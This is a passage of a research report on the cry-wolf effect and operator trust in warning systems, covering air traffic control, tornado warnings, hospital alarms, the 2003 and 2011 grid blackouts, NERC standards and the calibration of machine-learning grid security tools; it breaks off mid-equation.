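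The fear of misses is probably the most relevant explanation for a control room, where overlooking an insecure state can lead to a blackout. It suggests that operators with a low-PPV tool would keep checking the grid when the tool raised no alarm, despite an NPV of 99.995%. This would be safe but would take up the time the tool was meant to save. Operators would probably also judge a miss harshly if they found out about it, especially if they thought the case was easy. Müller cites earlier research in which people came to distrust detectors that failed on cases the people themselves found easy. The overload on the lines from Seattle to Renton would be such a case.

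### Unnecessary warnings that make sense

People react quite differently to a false alarm if they can see what set it off, but all these experiments group such alarms with the rest. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, had 64 people drive for about 27 minutes in a simulator, three quarters of them with a collision warning system. For one group, the system warned only of the five real hazards. For two other groups, it gave 12 additional warnings, so only 29% were true. In one of these two groups, the extra warnings came when something looked risky but turned out harmless, such as a car edging into the lane. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms. In the other group, the extra warnings came 100 metres before or after such an event and seemed random.

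Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms, when there was something to brake for, and after 35% of the random ones. When a real hazard developed, drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had experienced random alarms braked less often and had to swerve more often, much like drivers with no warning system. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with random alarms.

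The two systems had the same PPV, so the PPV can't explain the difference. Lees and Lee think the difference arises because drivers learn how the system works from unnecessary alarms but not from random ones. They advise designers to put more effort into removing random alarms than unnecessary ones.

In a control room, an unnecessary alarm corresponds to a nuisance warning. Operators might tolerate many of these if they can see which line would overload and by how much. A learned tool's mistakes could look more like random alarms, especially if its display doesn't explain its warnings. But the drive in Lees and Lee's study was short, and they expect that drivers might find unnecessary alarms annoying after longer exposure. The warnings also made no detectable difference when the final hazard appeared very suddenly.

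### When the tool is nearly always right

People can also trust a system too much. Complacency means failing to keep monitoring because the system has been reliable, and automation bias is the tendency to use a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. In Meyer's model, complacency is excessive reliance, while automation bias can also include excessive compliance, such as acting on a wrong recommendation. Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026) summarises a 2012 review of 74 studies in healthcare, aviation and other fields, which found automation bias to be a robust effect.

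Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They discuss incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air defence systems. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the first official investigation of a death caused by a self-driving vehicle, a test car that hit a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that complacency was a major factor in the crash and recommended that manufacturers monitor whether drivers are paying attention.

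Drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator may also have been waiting for the alarm. When nothing distracted them, drivers with the accurate warning system reacted to developing hazards more slowly than drivers with no system. Lees and Lee couldn't confirm the reason, because their systems never missed a hazard. In medical imaging, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports experiments in which people missed far fewer tumours when the computer had marked the right area, but relied too heavily on the marks, which is a problem when a tumour lies elsewhere.

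The harm from complacency depends on what the operator would otherwise have caught. Suppose an attentive operator working alone would find 80% of the 105 insecure cases in the worked example and overlook 21. Suppose also that the operator acts on every true warning, and that the tool's misses are no harder to spot than other cases. An operator who stays attentive when the tool gives no warning then catches four of its five misses and overlooks one case a year. A complacent operator overlooks all five, which is still far fewer than the 21 an attentive operator would overlook without the tool.

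This sum leaves out problems that the tool was never meant to find. A tool that screens for overloaded lines doesn't check voltage, for instance, and a complacent operator might take the absence of a warning to mean that the whole grid is secure. Wrong warnings can also distract even operators who aren't complacent from problems of another kind. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 99 airport security screeners with a system that marks possible explosives in X-ray images. When it wrongly marked a spot in bags that had a knife or gun elsewhere, screeners missed about 8% more knives. They recognised many of these marks as wrong, and their trust in the system was no lower than that of screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags.

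Huegli and colleagues don't think their screeners were complacent, since only 48 of the system's 80 alarms were correct. False alarms may give some protection against complacency. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which people who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed something. Students in laboratory experiments also tend to trust too little. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, they would have made better decisions by simply obeying the lights, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes such under-use as common. But the systems in these experiments make mistakes every few minutes, and complacency presumably develops only after a long run without mistakes.

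A learned tool with a PPV of 9% is therefore unlikely to make operators complacent. The danger grows if engineers remove most of the false alarms, because operators will then find it easier to trust the tool's silence while some misses remain. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which reliance dropped sharply after only a few misses, while it took a larger fall in the PPV to lower compliance. Those participants could find out about the misses, but a grid operator usually can't, so misplaced reliance on a tool could last for years.

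## Does the effect appear among trained professionals at work?

The cry-wolf effect appears in some workplaces but not others. Hospital staff often ignore or switch off alarms that are mostly false. Air traffic controllers who get many false alerts seem to respond to true ones as often and as quickly as those who get few. Outside the workplace, studies of how the public responds to tornado warnings disagree.

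Field studies, unlike the experiments, don't assign false alarms at random, so a control centre with more false alerts may also be busier or have more experienced staff. Their results need more careful interpretation than laboratory results, but they come from people who do the job every day and whose mistakes can be fatal.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are on course to come closer than the rules allow. The controller decides how to respond, much as a grid operator does with an advisory. Investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some aircraft collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in records of live traffic in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009).

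The researchers analysed 495 alerts from centres that handle aircraft en route between airports. Of these, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%, which means PPVs between 0.72 and 0.42. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers five facilities and has almost the same totals (497 alerts, 47% false). It also explains that the researchers used radar tracks to measure responses. They counted a change in an aircraft's trajectory as a response by the controller and used the timing of the change to work out the response time. They also recorded whether the two aircraft ended up too close together.

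Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response, but they found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. Controllers in those centres did not respond more slowly, and aircraft did not lose separation more often. One would expect a clear difference between the centres based on Manzey and colleagues' results for alarms that nobody could check.

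A higher share of unanswered alerts can look like a cry-wolf effect when there is none. Suppose that controllers everywhere respond to 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones (invented figures). Where 28% of alerts are false, about 30% of all alerts get no response. Where 58% are false, about 51% get no response, even though controllers respond to true alerts just as often.

The study is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one. About 270 of the alerts were true, and the comparison covers only five centres, which may differ in other ways. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithm did not need substantial changes.

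### Why controllers may be spared

Air traffic controllers often deal with a conflict before the alert sounds. The best figures on this come from *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), which matched 607 conflict alerts with voice recordings to find out what controllers said to the pilots, and when. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts.

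En route controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts. Across all the facilities, 67% of the aircraft that got a response got it before the alert, typically about a minute and a half before. When the alert came first, controllers took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds to give an instruction such as a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, although the same behavior would look like distrust in a laboratory.

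Controllers also often know why an alert has sounded. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts had a special status, such as military aircraft training in reserved airspace, and the controllers had agreed their flight paths in advance. Such alerts resemble the unnecessary alarms in Lees and Lee's driving simulator, which did no harm to drivers' trust. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA, put the absence of a cry-wolf effect down to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. (Rice also worked on the 2009 study.)

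Ruskin and colleagues add that an alert should count as false if the controller has already dealt with the conflict. By that definition, vigilant controllers produce more false alerts because they deal with more conflicts before the alert. A comparison between centres could then hide a real cry-wolf effect, because the centres with the most false alerts might also have the most attentive staff.

Allendoerfer and colleagues were more worried than Wickens's team. They estimated that up to 87% of en route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, and urged the FAA to make reducing them a top priority. They counted the 62% of alerts that controllers didn't respond to, plus about two thirds of the rest, where the controller had acted before the alert. This assumes that an unanswered alert was unnecessary if nothing went wrong afterwards, so the estimate can't distinguish controllers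 who rightly ignored an alert from those who neglected it and were lucky. They acknowledged that their data didn't show how nuisance alerts affected controllers' performance, and relied on research in other fields for that part of their case.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a lapse such as letting aircraft get too close. This is only partly reassuring, because an event seen zero times in n cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which here is about one in 500. Accidents caused by an ignored alert are presumably much rarer than that, so neither study could have detected them. The studies also may not be independent, since both cover five en route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis.

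### When almost every alert is false

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a much less reliable system. The researchers studied short-term conflict alerts, the last warning before a possible collision, in West African upper airspace from January to November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 alerts and judged 313 false. That is 99.4%, although the paper gives it as 99.99%, and the PPV was therefore 0.6%.

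The system tracks each aircraft both by radar and by the position the aircraft broadcasts. Most of the false alerts (229) occurred when the system failed to merge the two and treated one aircraft as two on top of each other. Another 29 came from pairs of false positions where there was no aircraft. The remaining 55 involved two aircraft that were far enough apart. Controllers had helped to cause these by closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace.

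The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

Nearly three quarters of the controllers said they still looked into alerts that were almost never true, whereas probability matching would predict almost no response. The alerts came only about once a day, fewer than the three a day in the worked example, and a single aircraft with two labels is presumably easy to recognise. But these are the controllers' own accounts, and with only two true alerts in 11 months, nobody could measure how well they responded to real danger. Diack and colleagues found no incidents, and suggest that controllers relied on other, more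 accurate alerts that warn of conflicts earlier.

The seven who inhibited the alerts are still a concern, because they wouldn't receive a true alert either. Ruskin and colleagues cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster as an extreme case. The rig's combustible gas alarm had been off for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew at night.

### Tornado warnings

There is far more data on weather warnings, but it comes from the public rather than professionals. Forecasters call 1 minus the PPV the "false alarm ratio", which is different from the false alarm rate. The ratio is about 75% for US tornado warnings and varies by location.

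*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used that variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The model controlled for other factors, such as tornado strength and warning time. Still, casualties are only an indirect measure of whether people took shelter.

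Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, within about a month of each, and compared what people had done with their county's false alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with a higher ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. Yet the ratio didn't predict how common people thought false alarms were, so it is unclear how it could have affected their behavior. People may have had a sense of the record without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may have differed in some other way, which is difficult to rule out with so few counties.

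The largest of these surveys found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people online across 12 southeastern states. On average, participants guessed that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false, but the actual figure for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

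This result doesn't clearly contradict the other two, because nearly all the participants lived in counties with very poor warning records. For about 30% of them, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. Comparing bad records with slightly worse ones could easily miss an effect that appears between good and bad records.

False alarms that everybody hears about may do more damage. The science magazine Nautilus reports that in Carnation, a small town in Washington state, a siren that warns of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in 2020, people tried to flee and got stuck in traffic. Now, when the siren sounds, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds nobody else there. But the head of the local senior centre says the false alarms have left the centre better prepared.

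### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals provide the most evidence of professionals who stop responding to alarms. According to earlier research cited in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (2020), 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a literature review, links such alarms to mistrust, delayed responses, and staff turning alarms down or disabling them.

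A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, gives a rough idea of how common such problems are. Of 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and four a mixture. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. In other cases, staff worn out by earlier experience deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms.

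These counts show the direction of the effects but not their size, and they don't separate responses to true alarms from responses to false ones, as Wickens's team did. "Alarm fatigue" also covers two problems. A nurse may ignore an alarm because it is probably false, which is the cry-wolf effect, or because three others are sounding at the same time. More accurate alarms solve the first problem but not necessarily the second, since a ward can also have too many true alarms.

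Timing and relevance matter too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. One participant reported no fatigue, because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them. If operators never complain about a new grid tool's false warnings, engineers should probably worry that the operators have stopped reading them.

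### Which setting is most like a grid control room?

The settings differ in four ways that could explain why the effect appears in some and not others. The entries below are rough judgements, and the last column refers to contingency warnings.

| | Air traffic control, en route | Tornado warnings | Hospital ward | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person check the warning? | Yes, on the radar display within seconds | Partly, by looking outside or asking others | Yes, at the bedside | Yes, within minutes, but the check may repeat the tool's mistake |
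| How soon is the truth clear? | Usually within minutes | Within hours, but nobody announces a false alarm | Often at the bedside | Often never |
| What does a needless response cost? | Little for a radio call, more for a change of course | Some time in a shelter | A walk and an interruption | Anything from almost nothing to cutting off customers |
| How many warnings compete? | Usually few | Two or three a year | Many | Few on a quiet day, many in a storm |

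On a quiet day, a grid control room is most like an air traffic control centre. In both, a trained person watches the system continuously, has a mental picture of it and can check a warning against other information. These conditions make it less likely that grid operators would respond to false warnings the way students did.

But the controllers who showed no cry-wolf effect had PPVs of 0.42 or more. The tool in the worked example has a PPV of about 0.09, between those values and the 0.006 in West Africa, where about a quarter of the controllers surveyed had given up on the alerts. So nobody has shown that professionals would keep heeding a tool like it.

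Controllers also had the advantage of being able to picture conflicts, which operators often lack. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. They apparently left more of the monitoring to the system but heeded its alerts less. An operator can picture what happens on the parallel lines from Seattle to Renton, but can hardly picture the effects of thousands of contingencies across a whole region. Operators may therefore be least inclined to believe a learned tool about the problems they can't foresee, where it would be most useful.

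Grid warnings are more like tornado warnings in that people learn little afterwards about whether a warning was correct. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody tells the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. People can at least find out whether a tornado came, which shows whether the warning was false, but the absence of an event doesn't show that a contingency warning was false. Operators who count every warning without an event as false will think the tool is worse than it is.

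During a storm, grid operators, like staff on a hospital ward, get many warnings at once and have little time to check any of them. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025), a paper on industrial control rooms, lists tightly coupled equipment among the common causes of nuisance alarms. Few systems are as tightly coupled as a power grid, where losing one line changes the flows on many others and could set off dozens of warnings about a single problem.

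Responding to a warning is also more expensive on the grid than in air traffic control. In the FAA's study of conflict alerts, controllers radioed an advisory or alert to more than 90% of the aircraft they responded to, but told only about a third to change course, speed or height. Allendoerfer and colleagues attribute this to how little effort a radio call takes. Redispatch is far more expensive, so an operator has more reason than a controller not to act on a doubtful warning. Operators might respond to more warnings if they also had an easy response to doubtful ones, such as asking an engineer to study the case and draw up a plan.

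## Why have grid operators distrusted their analysis tools?

Grid operators have distrusted their analysis tools mainly because the network models behind them were often wrong or out of date, and because the tools sometimes gave no result. False warnings contributed, but nobody seems to have worked out how much. Much of the evidence comes from investigations of two large blackouts, in 2003 and 2011, and some of it suggests that operators trusted the tools too much.

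### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it began in northern Ohio, where three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and tripped between 15:05 and 15:41. FirstEnergy ran the local grid, and its reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored the wider region and was supposed to warn companies of approaching trouble.

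MISO's state estimator was not working for most of that afternoon. At about 12:15, it produced a result with an unacceptably large error because the model showed a line as in service when it wasn't. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00, but forgot to turn the trigger back on before going to lunch.

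MISO discovered the mistake at about 14:40, but the estimator still failed to solve. Another line had tripped in a neighbouring region at 14:02, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically. An engineer suggested that this line was the cause, but an operator wrongly replied that it was in service. About 20 minutes later, they phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and confirmed that it was out. RTCA finally ran at 15:41, and both programs were back in automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread out of control.

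Once the first of the three lines had tripped at 15:05, losing the second would have overloaded another line. A working real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) tool could have warned of this more than 20 minutes before the second line tripped.

FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis program, but its operators didn't run it when a large generator shut down at 13:31, or after the first line tripped. The company didn't routinely run such studies, and the Task Force's account of the afternoon doesn't explain why. Distrust is one possible reason, but FirstEnergy was not unusual. Many grid companies didn't use real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) at the time, and others ran it only after something significant had happened. Even MISO considered its state estimator and RTCA still under development.

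### Too much trust in silence

FirstEnergy's operators put too much trust in another tool, their alarm software. It stalled shortly after 14:14, and they got no warning that it had. For more than an hour, they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

AEP, a neighbouring grid company, phoned FirstEnergy's operators at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line between the two companies that had tripped and reconnected. The operators answered that they had seen no alarm, and didn't pursue it. Power plants also called about strange readings, but the operators didn't believe that their lines were failing until about 15:42. In Meyer's terms, this was misplaced reliance on a system that could no longer warn them.

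People at other companies had doubts too. At 15:20, AEP treated a substation's own record of the trip as a "fluke". At 15:35, it asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power transfers to relieve an overloaded line. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators wanted to know why this one was so large before acting on it. The line tripped while they were discussing it. Their caution was reasonable, and the Task Force calculated that the cut would have had little effect anyway. But the delay shows that an unusual recommendation can take longer to check than an emergency allows.

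Only one detail in the report resembles a cry-wolf situation. MISO's contingency analysis apparently showed several hundred violations around 15:00, including some on FirstEnergy's grid, which MISO's operators discussed with PJM. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the program was effectively out of service at the time. If the list appeared, operators would have struggled to pick out the violations that mattered, especially with software they considered immature. But the Task Force doesn't say whether the operators thought the violations were false.

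### From missing tools to unused ones

The blackout led to a long effort to get better tools into control rooms. NERC's *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations* (2008) drew on three years of fact-finding, including what NERC called the most comprehensive survey ever of the industry's practices. According to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016), the 2008 report recommended standards that would make five tools mandatory, including alarms, the state estimator and contingency analysis, which indicates that these tools were still optional. It also recommended a minimum availability for alarm tools.

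On 8 September 2011, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line set off cascading outages that left 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, Mexico. The official investigation blamed poor planning and, again, operators' limited awareness of the grid's condition. It recommended that companies make sure their real-time tools were adequate, working and run often enough.

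Before the 2011 blackout, staff at some companies weren't using the contingency results from their tools because the underlying models were inaccurate. Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013) write in *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability* that the investigation identified this as a major issue. The models covered neighbouring grids poorly, and in some cases also the lower-voltage lines in a company's own area.

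Whitely and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence of distrust, from interviews with operators, engineers and managers at 11 organisations in the Western Interconnection. They found that operators sometimes didn't rely on RTCA because they believed its results gave no useful guidance. When the modelling is imperfect, they write, the results are "worthless and ignored". The organisations were not a representative sample and nobody checked their accounts independently, so the interviews are better evidence of why operators distrust RTCA than of how many do.

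Much of the trouble came from out-of-date models. Many switches have no telemetry, and the model assumes they are closed unless somebody enters their positions by hand. The state estimator can fill in a missing flow measurement but not a missing switch position. Companies also tended to update the model only every two or three months, while construction crews worked to their own deadlines. At one large company, managers let a project connect before it was in the model because missing its date would have incurred heavy contract penalties. The real-time analysis was then wrong until the next update. California's grid operator avoided this by refusing to energise new equipment until the model included it.

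Companies also needed data from their neighbours, but some neighbours refused to share it or asked for a justification for every data point. They worried that others would use the data against them in a dispute or to gain an advantage in the electricity market.

One small grid company did without these tools because it saw little use for them, not because past errors had made it distrust them. It said it would install them if forced to. Its operators knew the grid's few possible configurations well, and Whitely and colleagues thought the operators could run it reliably without such software.

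### How a wrong model misses problems and invents them

A single wrong switch position can hide a serious problem. Suppose one of the three parallel lines from Seattle to Renton is out of service and the other two are at about 70% of their limit. The model shows all three in service, and there are too few measurements nearby to expose the mistake. The model therefore spreads the same power over three lines, at about 47% each. In the model, if one line tripped, the other two would carry 70% each, so RTCA gives no warning. In reality, if one of the two working lines tripped, the other would carry about 140% of its limit.

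Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) can also give false warnings when it leaves out remedial action schemes, which automatically switch off a generator or a line when they detect a particular condition. Many grids in western North America have these schemes, but Whitely and colleagues found that modelling of them was still at an early stage. If RTCA omits a scheme that the operator knows is active, its list of contingencies is wrong, and the operator turns to direct measurements instead.

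In a hypothetical case, a power station sends 1,000 megawatts over two lines, each with a limit of 700. If one line trips, a remedial action scheme immediately cuts the station's output by 400 megawatts, so the other line carries 600, or 86% of its limit. If the model used for real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) omits the scheme, RTCA calculates that the other line would carry all 1,000 megawatts, or 143% of its limit, and falsely reports a harmful contingency on every run while the station is at full output. At one run every five minutes, that is 288 false warnings a day.

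An operator who knows about the scheme will soon learn to skip this warning, which is sensible until somebody turns the scheme off for maintenance. The warning is then true, but it looks the same as it did when it was false. Including the scheme in the model doesn't completely solve the problem, because the model also needs data on whether the scheme is armed, and companies didn't always agree on what "armed" meant.

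Operators can see why these warnings appear, as drivers could with the unnecessary alarms in Lees and Lee's driving simulator, and that should limit the damage to trust. But Whitely and colleagues say that operators who know a model is inaccurate also come to mistrust the other tools that depend on it. A problem with one contingency could therefore lead operators to distrust a whole set of programs.

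RTCA can also miss problems even when the model is perfect. Anderson and colleagues point out that it generally doesn't follow a cascade. If losing one line would overload a second until it tripped, RTCA reports the overload but leaves the second line in the calculation, so it may not show what would fail next. It also checks results only against limits engineers set in advance, and can't work out new limits as conditions change.

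### Who gets to see how good an analysis is?

NERC responded to doubtful results with two standards meant to tell people how good each result is: TOP-010 for the companies that run the grid and IRO-018 for reliability coordinators. Both require written criteria for the quality of the incoming data and the analysis, a way to indicate that quality, and steps for dealing with problems.

The standards don't guarantee that operators see all of this. Companies must show operators the quality of the data, but they only have to show the quality of the analysis to "operating personnel", a term that includes support staff in the 2016 petition. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) says the standards don't require companies to show operators the quality of the analysis, because other staff sometimes monitor the results. An operator could therefore see a list of violations while only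 an engineer elsewhere knows that the program failed to solve dozens of other contingencies.

The suggested criteria also do little to test whether warnings are true. For RTCA, they include the number of unsolved contingencies, the time since the last solution and the number of steps the program needed to reach it. These show whether the program is running properly. A program missing a remedial action scheme could pass all these checks and still give the same false warning 288 times a day. Whitely and colleagues recommended the more relevant measure of checking whether RTCA had correctly analysed the contingencies that later happened. That would give operators real evidence, but slowly, because most contingencies never happen.

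Warnings about quality can also be false. NERC suggests alerting staff when a quality measure is more than two standard deviations from normal, and treating three as severe. If the measure followed a bell curve, it would be more than two standard deviations off in the bad direction by chance on about 2.3% of runs, which is six or seven alerts a day at one run every five minutes. Severe alerts would occur by chance about once every two or three days. NERC advises companies to review their measures periodically to reduce false positives.

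The standards also address the silent failure at FirstEnergy. Companies must have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software stops working, and the monitor should be designed to keep running if that software stalls. This probably gives operators better reason to rely on their alarms than any improvement to the alarms themselves, because operators can only take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong if they know the system is still running.

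In a later review, mostly about what happens when tools fail, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), NERC and its regional bodies met staff of nine reliability coordinators and grid companies. FERC (2021) reports that operators were prepared for limited failures because they had backup systems and data. But in the rare event that their main tools failed or they lost a lot of data for more than two hours, they would need other tools and data sources.

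In *Real-time Assessments*, Calhoun and Thiry (2021) turned the review into questions for control room staff about how they distinguish a fault in the data from one in the model, and when they should stop relying on the state estimator. They also recommended ways to show operators how inaccurate data affects what is on their screens. MISO's staff had faced much the same problems 18 years earlier.

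An operator's job also includes doubting the software. *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, describes the required assessment of the grid as a human assessment of information from RTCA, the state estimator and other sources. An operator who sets aside an RTCA warning after checking it is therefore doing what the rules intend, but the cry-wolf effect begins when the operator stops checking.

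### Engineers and operators

The people who build the tools often have different backgrounds from the people who use them. Anderson and colleagues write that engineers tend to have advanced degrees and experience with mathematical models. Operators in the United States usually come from field work on lines and substations, or from running reactors and power systems on naval ships. An engineer's model treats two transformers with the same rating as identical, but an operator knows that each has its own sound, vibration and temperature.

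Because of these differences, engineers appreciate novelty in tools, while operators are sceptical of new ones and require "extreme consistency, availability, reliability, accuracy". A low false alarm rate meets only some of these requirements. A learned tool could have a high PPV and still lose operators' confidence if it is unavailable for an hour during a storm or gives different answers to two cases that look the same.

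The comparison draws on earlier research and gives no survey figures, so it is best treated as rough. It may also be becoming outdated. In 2013, Whitely and colleagues already saw younger, more engineering-minded staff replacing experienced operators, and thought this could lead control rooms to rely more on analytical tools. These newer operators might be more willing to try a machine-learning tool, but they would also have less knowledge of their own to check it against.

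### How much of this is a cry-wolf effect?

The causes of distrust fall into four groups, and reducing false alarms would not help equally with all of them.

| Cause | Example | Would fewer false alarms help? |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings | RTCA omits a remedial action scheme and reports an overload that the scheme would prevent | Yes, directly |
| Missed problems | In 2003, AEP's contingency analysis covered too few of FirstEnergy's lines to foresee an overload | No, and a higher warning threshold could make misses more common |
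| No solution | MISO's state estimator fails to solve because a line's status is wrong | No |
| Results that operators can't check | RTCA depends on switches without telemetry, or on a neighbour's grid that the operator can't see | Partly, because there would be fewer results to check |

Only false warnings can cause a cry-wolf effect in the strict sense. An unsolved contingency is a borderline case, because operators have to treat it as a possible voltage collapse. If most unsolved contingencies turn out to be caused by errors in the model, operators could start to take them less seriously.

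The cry-wolf effect probably explains only a minor part of the recorded distrust. In 2003, the main problems were tools that were missing, unused or broken, and one that operators trusted too much. The operators interviewed in 2013 did ignore RTCA, but they said this was mostly because of known faults in the model. Operators who ignore results for that reason can start using them again once the model is fixed, whereas those who have become used to ignoring warnings may not notice the improvement.

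In practice, distrust that began with false alarms is hard to separate from distrust that began with faulty models. Operators often learn that a model is wrong by investigating a warning that turns out to be false, and they may remember the faulty model better than the warnings that revealed it. More of the distrust could therefore have begun with false alarms than the interviews suggest.

Neither the Task Force nor Whitely and colleagues measured how operators' responses changed with the false alarm rate of their tools, and the comparison by Anderson and colleagues includes no such figures. A study like the one Wickens and colleagues did with radar tracks should be possible on the grid. Companies already archive RTCA results and operators' logs to prove they follow the standards. Researchers could rerun old warnings with a corrected model to find the false ones, and check whether operators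 took longer to act on true warnings in control rooms where more warnings had been false.

Until somebody does this, it would be a mistake to assume that operators will trust a learned tool just because it gives fewer false alarms than RTCA. If the tool takes its input from the same state estimator, operators who already distrust the estimator would have good reason to doubt the tool before it makes any mistakes of its own.

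## How do learned grid tools decide when to warn, and how often are they wrong?

A learned grid tool usually estimates the probability that a case is insecure and warns when that probability exceeds a threshold. In simulated tests on the kinds of fault they were trained on, recent tools caught roughly 90% to 98% of insecure cases and gave false warnings in about 1% to 3% of secure ones. They did much worse on faults in new places and on grids they were not trained on. These tests assume that the input data are correct, so a faulty state estimate could cause additional errors.

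### From simulated faults to a probability

Many of these tools assess dynamic security, meaning whether the grid would survive the first seconds after a fault, and not only where the flows would settle. Assessing it properly requires simulating the whole disturbance. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) reports that one such simulation of the French grid takes about 57 seconds on a computing cluster. A trained model produces a result in well under a tenth of a second.

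The work of building the model comes earlier. Engineers first collect thousands of operating conditions, some from records and some invented. For a small test grid with six buses (connection points), Cremer and Strbac drew random loads between 50 and 150 megawatts and calculated the cheapest way for three generators to supply them. They then removed a line from each case and checked whether the grid stayed within its limits, allowing small corrections to the generators' output. If it didn't, they labelled the case insecure. (They designed the method for dynamic security but tested it on these simpler limits.)

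The model then learns patterns that link the conditions before the fault to the labels. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the flow on a particular line is above a certain value. Cremer and Strbac also used AdaBoost to build 100 small trees one after another, giving more weight each time to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. The weighted share of trees that classify a case as "insecure" is its score, between 0 and 1.

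A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such cases are insecure. To turn scores into probabilities, Cremer and Strbac set aside 875 cases and fitted an S-shaped curve to them:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(a × score + b))

Calibration sets the numbers a and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of the result is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an insecure case and 0 for a secure one. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

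Cremer and Strbac used a variant in which they sorted the cases by probability, split them into equal groups, and averaged the squared gap between each group's mean probability and its actual share of secure cases. Calibration cut this figure from 0.077 to 0.003, so a typical gap shrank from about 28 percentage points to about 5. The variant doesn't measure whether a tool can tell secure cases from insecure ones, so a useless tool that gave every case the same probability, equal to the base rate, would score close to 0.

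### How high should the threshold be?

The comparison of costs that tells an operator whether a warning is worth checking can also tell a tool whether to send one. Suppose that p is the probability that a case is insecure, C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss is the cost of a miss. The tool should warn when silence has the higher expected cost:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

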